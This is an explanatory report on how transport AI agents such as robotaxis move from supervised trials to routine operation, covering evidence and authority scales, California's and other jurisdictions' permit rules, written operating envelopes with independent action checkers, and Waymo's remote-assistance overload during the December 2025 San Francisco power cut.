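# Evidence for Moving AI Agents in Transport from Supervised Trials to Long-Running Operation

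## What a trial shows and what routine operation requires

An AI agent in transport is a system that observes a traffic situation, chooses actions and carries them out, with or without human approval. A familiar example is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel. Other agents set the timing of traffic signals, and some research groups are building driving agents around language models, which use a description or an image of the road to choose the vehicle's next action. On public roads, an agent usually starts in a supervised trial, where it works in a real setting under restriction, for a limited time or in a limited area, and a person can step in. Sustained deployment is routine operation over a long period within declared limits, with monitoring, incident handling and audit.

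A good trial does not by itself justify sustained deployment. It shows that one version of a system did its job on selected streets, in selected weather, and with the help it had. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a record with no harm can result from light use, cautious operators, gaps in reporting, or luck. In a short trial, these are hard to distinguish from real safety. For example, almost any small fleet, even a badly driven one, can be expected to go a month without a fatal crash.

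Some faults also take time to appear. Yang and colleagues list sensor drift, mechanical wear, thermal effects, the build-up of stored memory and changes in how people behave around the machine. A six-week pilot can end before any of these matters, but most of them will probably affect a three-year service, during which its developer will also replace the software many times.

A system can complete a trip and still break a serious rule along the way. In their survey, Yang and colleagues therefore measure safe success as the share of all trials in which the system finished its task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose a shuttle attempts 1,000 trips and completes 980, but runs a red light or commits another serious violation on 30 of the completed trips. Its completion rate is 98%, and its safe-success rate is (980 − 30) / 1,000, or 95%. The 20 abandoned trips also need to be classified,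 because pulling over to wait is a safe failure but stopping across a tram line is not. Since the safe-success rate gives every violation the same weight, Yang and colleagues also ask evaluators to report how severe the violations were and how often people had to intervene.

### Who does what in an automated car

Regulators use "the driving task" to mean what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. This definition appears in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for companies testing self-driving cars.

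The usual way to describe how much of this task a machine performs is with the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to level 2 the human drives, however much the car helps. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, counts a person who has to pay attention as still driving. At levels 3 to 5 the machine, called an automated driving system (ADS), performs the whole driving task.

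Level 3 and level 4 driving systems differ in what happens when they cannot continue driving. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, a level 3 system detects that it is about to leave its operating conditions or that something in it has failed, asks a person who is ready to take over, and switches off an appropriate time later. In a snowstorm, for example, the car may alert the driver to resume driving, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, cannot rely on a person to take over, so it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state in which a crash is less likely. A level 5 car is equally independent and has no limit on where or when it can drive.

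A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed it, including roads, speeds, weather and hours. A city-centre robotaxi might have an ODD of mapped streets with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, in any weather short of snow. Stopping at the edge of the ODD is the right response in principle, but a stopped car can itself cause problems. The California DMV has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it away.

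An SAE level describes the roles that designers gave to the human and the machine, not how well the car drives. A company that announces "level 4" is therefore stating what it intends the car to do. In SAE International's example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. By the same logic, a prototype is level 4 on its first day on the road, even with an engineer in the driver's seat, if its designers intend it to drive itself.

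A safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who can take over during testing. Once the safety driver is gone, people can still help from a distance. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal (go round the parked lorry, wait for the police officer), and the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time, so a company that relies on remote drivers still has people doing the safety driver's job, but from outside the vehicle. J3016 added both terms in 2021. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a contributor to the revision called this one of the more important changes.

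### The evidence gate

An evidence gate is a decision point where an agent gets more authority only if its developer has produced the stated evidence and the person who decides has accepted it. Its four parts are the claim, the evidence, the person who decides, and the authority granted.

A claim about a system must be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The car is safe" is too broad to test. Yang and colleagues say a claim should identify the system's configuration, tasks, environment and authority, along with the conditions and assumptions of the tests. The evidence must then concern that same system. Good results for an object detector do not show that the car brakes in time, and results for last year's software may not hold for this year's. Whoever decides whether to grant the system authority must be able to refuse, and any authority granted should extend no further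 than the claim. For example, evidence from dry streets in daylight supports operation only in those conditions.

Suppose a company has run fifteen cars for eight months on sixty blocks of a city centre, always with a safety driver, and now wants to remove the drivers. It might claim that, with nobody aboard to help, this software version can drive every trip on those blocks and reach a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue, without unreasonable risk to anyone. The claim would apply only at speeds up to 35 miles an hour, in daylight and without snow.

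The eight-month trial is useful evidence, but it measured the car and the safety driver together, so the crash count leaves out every crash the driver prevented. Worse, the company now proposes to rely on the car's own fallback, which the trial may have barely tested because the driver was there to take over first. The company therefore has to review the takeovers and estimate what the car would have done alone. It has to show that the car can stop in a sensible place after a sensor fails or when a street is closed, without the safety driver intervening. It also has to show that remote assistance works with the mobile network's actual delays.

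California also requires more of companies that test without a safety driver. Every applicant for a testing permit must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company that tests with a safety driver can leave out the ODD, remote operations, dealings with first responders and the prevention of misuse. For tests without one, the California DMV requires all four, including the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The company must also have already tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD as closely as practicable.

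In this example, the DMV decides, and it may consult outside experts on the safety case. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), stresses that the department has a lot of discretion because it "shall approve" a sufficient application for testing but also determines what is sufficient. Where no law requires a permit, someone inside the company decides, perhaps the person whose launch date depends on the decision. Internal approval can still work, but an outsider has less reason to trust it.

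If the decider says yes, the approval covers only what the company claimed, which is that this software version can drive on the specified blocks during the specified hours without a safety driver. Driving at night or on the motorway needs separate approval. An agent's authority envelope is the full set of limits on it, covering its operating conditions, permitted actions, software version, supervision and fallback. The decider can also grant less than the company asked for, such as twenty blocks instead of sixty, and should set an end date or list the changes that would require a new decision. California's testing permits last two years, and the manufacturer must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles which software version each test vehicle carries.

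### Five settings for evidence

Gates for different agents are easier to compare when they share a vocabulary for how realistic the evidence is. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a preprint that reviews transport systems built around foundation models (large general models such as language or vision-language models) and grades the setting in which researchers evaluated each system.

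| Level | Setting | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| E0: conceptual | A design, a use case or an unmeasured demonstration | – |
| E1: offline | Fixed data, such as historical records, replayed drives or static benchmarks | Experiments on some other component |
| E2: interactive simulation | A simulator or digital twin that responds to the system's outputs | Replay of recorded data; graphics alone |
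| E3: controlled real-world evaluation | A real transport environment under restriction: test track, supervision, shadow mode or limited pilot | Offline field data; speed tests on vehicle hardware; anecdotal demonstrations |
| E4: sustained deployment | Routine or repeated real-world operation, over a period that suits the task, within declared limits | A short pilot; a one-off demonstration; repeated simulation |

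Some of these classifications are stricter than a newcomer might expect. A model that processes a million miles of recorded driving is at E1, because its outputs don't change what happens next in the recording. Real vehicle hardware wired to a simulator is normally E2. Shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data and its operators record its choices without carrying them out, can count as E3 if the operators also record the real outcomes. When in doubt, Sabir and colleagues assign the lower level.

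A trial becomes a service at the boundary between E3 and E4. In the preprint, E3 requires a defined protocol in a real environment, with the system in the loop and a record of outputs, outcomes, interventions or comparisons. E4 requires documented duration and scope, outcomes tracked over time, continuous monitoring, handling of incidents or interventions, governance, and evidence of audit. The preprint's closing roadmap also requires that the audit be independent and that the operator have evidence that the complete system stays within its authorised envelope. A limited pilot is E3 however well it goes. The fifteen cars with safety drivers are at E3, and their first driverless weeks would be too.

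Deployment has a different meaning in law. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. A fleet can therefore count as deployed on the day its permit takes effect, even with no E4 evidence.

This scheme comes from one preprint and is not a standard. Sabir and colleagues don't say how long a suitable period is, so two careful readers could disagree about whether six months is enough. They built the scale for foundation-model systems, so applying it to robotaxis in general goes beyond its intended use. When they regraded their 42 groups of studies with the earlier labels hidden, 37 received the same E level before the team settled the differences. That consistency is decent, but the same author-led process produced both rounds, and the preprint doesn't claim agreement between independent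 coders. An E4 grade also doesn't mean a system is safe, because a fleet with a poor crash record would qualify if that record were honestly documented over two years under proper monitoring and audit. Among the systems the review covers, one group of studies reached E3 and none reached E4.

### Why authority needs its own scale

The same preprint separately classifies how much an agent may do. At A0 the agent has no authority to act. At A1 it recommends actions that someone else implements, as when an engineer enters a suggested signal plan by hand. At A2 it executes bounded actions delegated to it. At A3 it does so repeatedly within a defined operational envelope, a term that extends the idea of the ODD to signals and other non-vehicle systems.

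An agent can rate high on authority and low on evidence, or the reverse. One that sets every light in a simulated city without approval holds A3 authority on E2evidence, but its ability to manage a real junction is unknown. In shadow mode, a system is tested on live traffic, but its choices have no effect. Sabir and colleagues grade capability on a third scale and treat authority as a separate descriptor. They argue that what a system demonstrably does is a separate question from where it has been tested, and that strength on one cannot make up for weakness on the other. For example, LLMLight, a language model that chooses signal phases in a traffic simulator, earns their highest capability grade because updated traffic conditions change its later decisions, but its evidence is still E2. Their explicit argument is about capability, but it extends readily to authority. A single "maturity"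 score would let impressive simulator results compensate for missing evidence from the road.

A four-value authority scale is too coarse for an actual gate, though. The fifteen cars already drove repeatedly within a defined envelope while their safety drivers watched, which arguably makes them A3. Removing the drivers is the most consequential step in the programme, but the cars would still be A3 because human supervision is one of the conditions inside the envelope. Whoever writes the gate therefore has to state those conditions explicitly.

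## The permits between testing and commercial service

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules the state approved on 28 April 2026, a company moves through these stages in order. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), gives the mileage required in each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light-duty vehicles and 500,000 for heavy-duty ones. Heavy-duty vehicles are those with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, from large delivery trucks to articulated lorries. Before April, California barred automated vehicles of that size from public roads.

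### Testing with a driver

The first permit requires a company to describe its safety case, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and put a safety driver behind the wheel. It doesn't require any prior miles on public roads. Members of the public may ride along, but the testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (Article 3.7) forbid the company to take any payment for carrying them.

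With freight, however, a company can charge for the goods its automated lorry carries while the California DMV still classes the lorry as a test vehicle. The department confirms this in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the rules and replies to public comments.

### The miles before each permit

Before applying for driverless testing, a company with light-duty vehicles must have driven them 50,000 miles with the automated system in control and a safety driver aboard, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. The fifteen cars from the earlier example would reach that total in eight months if each averaged about 14 such miles a day.

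A second 50,000 miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat, comes before deployment.

| Step | Light-duty | Low-speed | Heavy-duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a driver | 10,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
| Before driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 10,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |
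| Before a significant change to a permit | 25,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

The low-speed column covers vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles an hour, such as campus shuttles. A level 3 car skips the driverless phase, because it will always have a person in the driver's seat. Its maker can apply for deployment after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

The DMV does not tell light-duty companies how to divide their test miles among streets, hours or kinds of weather. A company must cover its whole domain, but it could still drive most of the miles on its easiest roads. The wording for trucks is stricter and also requires testing in all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

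Truck developers can log up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles in other states. The other 100,000 must come from the intended operating domain in California, because the department considers traffic on some of the state's freeways, including those around Los Angeles, Long Beach and the Bay Area, to be unusual. The out-of-state roads must be either "the same" as the Californian ones, meaning identical in road type, lanes, speeds, environment and traffic, or "comparable", meaning similar enough in the important respects to show that the truck could operate safely in California. The department judges comparability case by case. Miles on a long desert interstate would probably support an application for a similar Californian freeway, but would help much less with one that included the roads around a port.

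The out-of-state allowance is less clear for deployment. Article 3.8, the deployment rules in a separate California DMV *Order to Adopt*, permits 400,000 out-of-state miles "on either" testing permit and requires 100,000 California miles in each phase. The most natural reading is that the allowance applies to each phase separately. A truck would then reach driverless deployment after a million miles, as few as 200,000 of them in California.

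### The rest of the application

A company submits a year of operating data along with its mileage. An application for driverless testing includes the crash reports the company sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, as well as hard-braking events and failures that stopped the system from driving reliably. For deployment, a company with level 4 vehicles reports immobilizations instead of system failures, because there is no longer a driver in the car to take over when something breaks.

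The year limits how far back the data can go but sets no minimum length of operation. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in ten days, so their application would contain only ten days of driverless data. The DMV might well refuse it, but not because of the mileage rule. Slow faults such as sensor drift could easily fail to appear in so short a record.

Neither article sets a number of crashes, hard stops or immobilizations above which an application fails. The company has to provide the data, and the department decides how to interpret it.

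The safety case has to address five areas:

- Functional safety concerns hazards from parts that malfunction, such as a brake controller that fails.
- Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise with every part working as designed, for example when low sun blinds a healthy camera.
- Artificial intelligence safety covers risks peculiar to machine learning.
- Cybersecurity covers attacks on the vehicle and the systems that support it.
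- Operational safety covers the running of the fleet, including maintenance and staff.

The DMV asks each company to describe the case and how the evidence supports it, but does not require all the underlying evidence. It declined to name one standard, saying that no single standard covers all of automated driving. Each company therefore states which standards and methods it used, so the department must compare documents that may differ considerably.

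For driverless testing, the company also needs a backup communications network and a plan for a car that has stopped and cannot continue. It must explain how the car would come to a controlled stop if the automated system were too damaged to perform its own fallback. It must tell local authorities which roads it will use, when testing will start, what times it will take place, and how many vehicles will be involved. Since 1 July 2026, companies with light-duty vehicles have also had to certify that emergency officials can reach a staff member by phone within 30 seconds.

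### The decision, and what it leaves open

The DMV approves a deployment application if the company has submitted everything required and the department is satisfied that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. For vehicles without a driver, the department must first give public notice and wait 30 days. Unlike the two-year testing permits, a deployment permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

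Seven kinds of change send a company back to the department with an amended application:

- a different SAE level
- a different type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restriction
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each of these permits requires 25,000 miles of testing for light-duty vehicles and 250,000 miles for trucks. Up to 200,000 of the truck miles can come from other states.

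To extend a driverless testing permit, a company has to put safety drivers back in the cars for the 25,000 miles, but to extend a deployment permit, it can use miles driven with or without a safety driver. A company that already runs a commercial service can therefore open in a new city after 25,000 miles with safety drivers and no driverless testing there, if the department accepts its updated safety case. That is a quarter of the light-duty mileage that the original service needed, and it omits the phase in which the car would have had to rely on its own fallback in that city. The company's experience elsewhere is also evidence, though how much it counts depends on how similar the two cities are.

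New software is not on the list, so a company can replace the version it reported to the DMV without driving another qualifying mile. The evidence behind a permit may therefore concern a version that its cars no longer use. An early draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, but the department dropped the requirement after companies objected that the meaning of "material" was unclear. The department can still ask for the current safety case when it investigates an incident.

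Fleet growth is also missing from the list. The safety case description may include the expected fleet size, but adding more cars of an approved model doesn't require new test mileage. A service could grow from fifty cars to a thousand on the same permit, even though a thousand cars depend much more heavily on remote staff and the mobile network.

### A second permission for carrying passengers

A company with a DMV permit still needs any other licence its business requires. The permit allows a robotaxi company to drive its vehicles on public roads, but to sell rides it also needs a licence from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire.

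The commission has its own pilot and deployment programmes, each with a version for cars with drivers and one for cars without. A company must have its DMV permit before it applies. For driverless service, it must also submit a passenger safety plan covering situations that a driving test would miss, such as a passenger falling ill or strangers sharing a car. In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. Freight lorries carry no passengers, so they don't need this second approval.

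### The argument over fixed mileage

Companies objected to the mileage rules while the DMV was drafting them. Waabi, a developer of automated trucks, argued that a fixed minimum is an imperfect measure of safety and asked the department to count validated virtual testing toward the total. The argument has some merit, because half a million miles on a quiet motorway may include no pedestrian on the carriageway, while a simulator can produce a thousand variations of that event in an afternoon. Waabi also wanted the 250,000-mile requirement for permit changes to apply only to significant changes, not to adding identical vehicles.

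SVLG, a business association whose members include companies that test and deploy automated vehicles, objected more narrowly in a comment letter on a revised draft. It acknowledged that the draft required new miles for fewer changes than before, but considered some of the remaining requirements arbitrary, such as those for changing operating hours or adding a few local roads.

In the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department replies that the minimum gives it enough road data to compare a vehicle's actual performance with the claims in its safety case. It took the light-duty figures from the testing records of companies that had already received driverless permits. The truck figures come from fleet mileage in other states, and are higher because trucks travel further and faster. The department says it will review the safety case and the operating data as well as the mileage.

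This is a reasonable defence of requiring some minimum mileage, because a safety case is an argument by the company that wants the permit, and a regulator with no road data would have little to test it against. It's a weaker defence of 50,000 miles. A figure based on past successful applicants shows how far those companies had driven when they applied, which may have been more or less than they needed. The reply contains no calculation connecting 50,000 miles to a crash rate, and that distance is far too short to establish a rate for serious crashes.

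The department didn't directly answer the request about simulation. Under the adopted text, a company that wants to amend a deployment permit can use virtual simulation to support its updated safety case, but it still has to drive the 25,000 or 250,000 miles. That seems sensible, because simulation can widen the range of situations the safety case draws on, and the road miles help check whether the simulator resembles the road.

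Waabi got part of what it wanted on permit changes, since adding identical vehicles requires no new mileage. SVLG's complaint about hours still applies to the final rules. Extending a daytime service from Saturday to Sunday requires the same 25,000 miles as extending it into the night, although only the night extension involves a new driving problem.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local transport planning agency, has proposed a five-stage plan in which measured performance decides whether a company moves to the next stage. Suppose two companies each complete 50,000 driverless miles, and one has two cars stop in live traffic while the other has forty. Both have met California's mileage requirement, and the DMV's reviewers decide how much the difference in stops matters. With a performance threshold, the second company would know in advance that it had to improve before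 it could expand.

Performance thresholds also have problems. Someone has to choose the measures, and a company that knows them can favour streets where it will score well. Serious crashes are too rare in a small fleet to measure reliably, so the early stages would have to depend on more frequent events such as blocked lanes and hard stops. These are worth counting in themselves, but they are an uncertain guide to how often the cars will injure someone.

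### Great Britain's pilot route

Great Britain is running pilots ahead of a permanent system. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for full authorisation of self-driving vehicles, which the government plans to bring into force in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver needs four things:

1. Vehicle approval, which shows that the vehicle meets construction and safety standards.
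2. A Vehicle Special Order, which permits the use of a vehicle that departs from the ordinary rules on how vehicles are built and used.
3. Listing by the Secretary of State, under a 2018 law, as a vehicle that can safely drive itself. Listing also makes the insurer directly liable for a crash that the vehicle causes while driving itself.
4. A passenger permit, which replaces the usual taxi, private-hire or bus licensing for that service.

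Britain's passenger permit gives local government more power than it has in California. If a service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, must consent before the permit is granted. A Californian city receives notice of a deployment and can object, but it cannot veto either state permit. The British permit lasts at most five years, and its holder must publish reports on how the service protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people.

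A company can avoid most of this permitting process by keeping a licensed driver responsible for a licensed car. It can then carry paying passengers under ordinary private-hire law while its software does much of the driving. This is the simplest way to open early, and London's first robotaxi service did it. Like any supervised trial, such a service doesn't show how the software would perform without a human driver, even though it may look nearly finished to passengers.

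Britain's safety standard will come from a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government published in draft in June 2026. The 2024 Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a more demanding comparison than the average crash rate, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate out careful drivers. Someone has to estimate how a careful driver would have done on the same roads.

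### Lighter gates in Nevada and Texas

Nevada relies more on what companies certify about their own vehicles. A fully automated vehicle must be able to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, and a company needs another permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to sell rides. The state's August 2026 approvals capped fleet size. A cap limits how many cars can repeat the same mistake before anyone notices, though it doesn't show that the vehicles are safe. California sets no such cap at approval, although its DMV can reduce a fleet afterwards. A regulator that raised the cap in steps, reviewing the operating record before each increase, would tie fleet growth to evidence, which California's mileage rules don't do.

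A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must state that its vehicles can follow traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and reach a minimal risk condition, and that they are insured. It must also give the state a plan for first responders. The law sets no minimum mileage and requires no period of driverless testing. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, so most of the scrutiny comes after the service has started.

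Tesla launched its Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. The car would have trouble at California's first step, where the qualifying miles require a test driver seated where a person can steer and brake. Tesla would presumably have to fit temporary controls or persuade the DMV to accept miles from a closely related car. Any company that designs a car without driver controls would face the same problem, because California's permit sequence starts with a human driver and removes the driver later.

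### National and international vehicle rules

No US federal agency approves an automated car before it goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. A company whose design doesn't meet a standard can apply for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Congress has debated a national framework since 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which never became law. A 2026 House bill with the same name would require developers to prepare a safety case.

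The United Nations working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. Its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, decides on final adoption. Under the draft, assessors examine the manufacturer's safety case and safety management, the vehicle goes through track and road tests, and the manufacturer monitors it in service. The draft does not set a qualifying mileage as California does.

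The European Union has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A national authority examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and has the vehicle tested. If it approves the type, other member states recognise the approval. The 2022 rules limited production to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Approval covers only the vehicle, and each member state still decides where a driverless service may run.

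The table compares what each regime requires at the point of entry. It leaves out most of the reporting that follows.

| Regime | Who decides | Evidence | What becomes public | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, vehicle | DMV | Miles in each phase, a year of data, description of the safety case | Notice of a driverless deployment application; plan for first responders | Deployment permit with no end date |
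| California, paid rides | Public Utilities Commission | DMV permit; passenger safety plan for driverless service | Applications and operating reports, with redactions | Right to sell rides |
| Great Britain, pilots | Ministers, with local consent for taxi-like services | Vehicle approval, special order, listing, permit application | Permit holder's reports on passenger protection and accessibility | Passenger permit for up to five years |
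| Nevada | DMV and Transportation Authority | Mainly the company's certification | The approvals and their fleet caps | Service with a limited fleet |
| Texas | DMV | Company's statement; plan for first responders | No test record required at entry | Authorisation for commercial driverless operation |
| US federal | Manufacturer, subject to NHTSA investigation | Self-certification to vehicle standards | Recalls and crash data | Freedom to sell the vehicle, subject to state law on its use |
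| EU type approval; UN draft | National approval authority | Documents, safety audit, track and road tests | Little; the detailed evidence goes to the authority | Approval of a vehicle type |
| San Francisco proposal | Regulator, using performance measures | Measured performance at each of five stages | Outsiders could check a decision only if the measures were public | Advancement to the next stage |

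## Defining and enforcing what an agent may do

A permit limits where, when and how an agent may operate, but the company has to keep its vehicles within those limits on every trip. To do that, it needs an authority envelope written in terms that software can measure. For example, a programmer can code "End the trip if visibility falls below 150 metres", and an auditor can check afterwards that the vehicle complied, but "No bad weather" is too vague to code.

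The California DMV's deployment rules require companies to put some of their self-driving cars' operating limits in writing. An applicant must declare the operational design domain and list the common conditions that its cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog, black ice, wet roads or construction zones. It must also describe how the system reacts to those conditions and certify that it has designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside the declared domain. This certification covers only the design, so a regulator also needs operating data to learn how often cars in service drive themselves outside that domain.

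### A written envelope for a city robotaxi

The table gives a possible envelope for the fifteen cars from the earlier example, after the company has removed their safety drivers. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real permit.

| Element | Limit |
|---|---|
| Area | The sixty approved blocks |
| Road types | Mapped city streets; no motorways, car parks or railway crossings |
| Speed | The posted limit or 35 miles an hour, whichever is lower; 20 in rain |
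| Hours | Sunrise to sunset |
| Weather and surface | Visibility of at least 150 metres; no snow, ice or standing water across the lane |
| Sensors | All forward sensors working; after losing a side sensor, the car finishes its trip at 20 miles an hour or less |
| Data delay | Sensor data no more than 0.2 seconds old; no more than half a second each way to a remote assistant |
| Permitted actions | Driving, rerouting within the area, pulling over; crossing a solid line only with a remote assistant's approval |
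| Software | One named release and its matching map |
| Supervision | Nobody aboard; three trained remote assistants on duty, who answer 95% of requests within 15 seconds |
| Fallback | A stop at the kerb within 60 seconds; a stop in the lane only if the car can no longer steer or see |
| Excluded cases | Power cuts, flood warnings, emergency scenes, street events |

Some of these limits depend on one another. Rain and 35 miles an hour may each be acceptable alone but not together, so the speed limit drops in rain. The limit on data delay also depends on speed. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about three metres in 0.2 seconds, so data older than that would misplace a nearby pedestrian by more than three metres.

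A car cannot detect every excluded case by itself. Its cameras can detect one dark traffic light, but not that a third of the city has lost power. The company therefore needs information from the electricity supplier or the city, and has to name the person who acts on it. The envelope also has to apply to the remote staff. Otherwise, an assistant trying to help could send a car around a roadblock and into a street that the permit excludes.

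### Enforcement from first warning to restart

A car has to begin its fallback before it reaches an operating limit, because stopping safely takes time. If fog is cutting visibility by 50 metres a minute and the car may need a minute to find a kerb, a car that must not drive with less than 150 metres of visibility has to begin its fallback when visibility falls to 200 metres.

The most important evidence about detection is how often a car leaves its envelope without detecting it and carries on as normal. Reviewers cannot get this number from the car's own log, which omits whatever the car failed to detect. They have to compare the car's movements with another record, such as weather-station data, the city's list of road closures, or a random sample of camera footage.

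The false-alarm rate also matters. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 junctions in a week, five of them outside the operating envelope, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most five true ones. Each false alarm causes a needless stop or request for help. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more junctions that are outside the envelope. A company should therefore report both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, measured with the same settings on the same roads.

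The next step is to check each action before the car carries it out. The planner, the component that chooses the car's path, might propose a left turn at 25 miles an hour. A checker compares this with the envelope and allows it, modifies it (for example, by lowering the speed to 20 miles an hour because it is raining) or refuses it. If the planner has no acceptable alternative, the fallback begins.

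The checker should be independent of the planner. If the planner checked its own proposals, the mistake behind a bad proposal would usually lead it to approve that proposal. For example, a planner that has classified floodwater as wet tarmac will approve driving through it. A separate checker can also be much simpler, which makes it easier to test thoroughly, and it can stay the same while the developer updates the planner every few weeks.

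Sabir and colleagues similarly argue that transport systems built around foundation models should leave hard constraints, safety fallback and final authority to accountable humans or to specialist systems that can be verified independently. None of the 42 groups of studies they reviewed provided substantive evidence about robustness and failures, which makes it hard to argue that a foundation model should check itself.

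Two components with separate code can still fail together if they share a camera, a map or a power supply. Suppose the planner proposes a forbidden action once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one in 100 of these. If their errors are unrelated, a forbidden action gets through once in 100,000 hours. If half the forbidden proposals come from a camera fault that also stops the checker from detecting them, one gets through about every 2,000 hours. Engineers should therefore test the checker with corrupted shared inputs, and report how many forbidden actions it let through and how many acceptable ones it blocked.

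A car that cannot continue has to reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's definition of this condition doesn't mention obstruction, so a car stopped in a traffic lane outside a fire station might satisfy it. The deployment rules add that, after a system failure, the car should move a safe distance from active lanes as far as practicable. Evidence on how cars reach this condition should include the typical and slowest times to a safe stop, and the share of stops that ended at a kerb, in a live lane, in a junction or on rails.

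A stopped car may then need a remote assistant. The company should report how many assistants are on duty per vehicle, how long they take to respond, and how long each case lasts. It should also give figures for the busiest hour and run a drill in which many cars request help at once, because an average over a quiet month is a poor measure of capacity. Communications failures need a separate test. California already requires a backup network, and engineers can cut both the main and backup links during a trial to see whether the car continues within its limits, pulls over or blocks the road.

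Someone also has to decide when a car may return to service. After a brief sensor fault, the car can resume on its own once the sensor passes a check. After a problem that affected many cars, a named manager should confirm that the cause is gone, then restart a few cars before the rest. The share of restarted cars that soon stop again for the same reason would show whether the manager restarted them too early.

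### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's rule is that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

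The cars managed fairly well at first. As the blackout continued into the evening and they met more junctions without working traffic lights, their requests increasingly overloaded the remote-assistance system, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Cars waited in the road for answers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that over 1,500 cars could not move for at least two minutes. This figure may count some cars more than once, since Waymo's national fleet was only about 3,000.

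The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) found that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that had to be retrieved by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

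Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. That is plausible, since police were directing traffic by hand, but it doesn't explain why individual robotaxis blocked emergency crews.

A single fault in the electricity network was enough to make cars all over the city uncertain in the same way on the same evening, even if every car was working. They all depended on the same group of remote operators to resolve the uncertainty. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for its roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

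A rough calculation shows how quickly 70 operators can fall behind. If each request takes a minute to answer and each car normally sends one an hour, a fleet of 3,000 cars generates 50 requests a minute, which the operators can handle. If 1,000 cars then stop at dark signals and send requests at once, the other 2,000 still need about 33 answers a minute. That leaves about 37 a minute for the stalled cars, so the last of them waits about 27 minutes. It may then meet another dark signal at the next junction. If the 70 operators work in shifts, fewer are on duty and the wait is longer.

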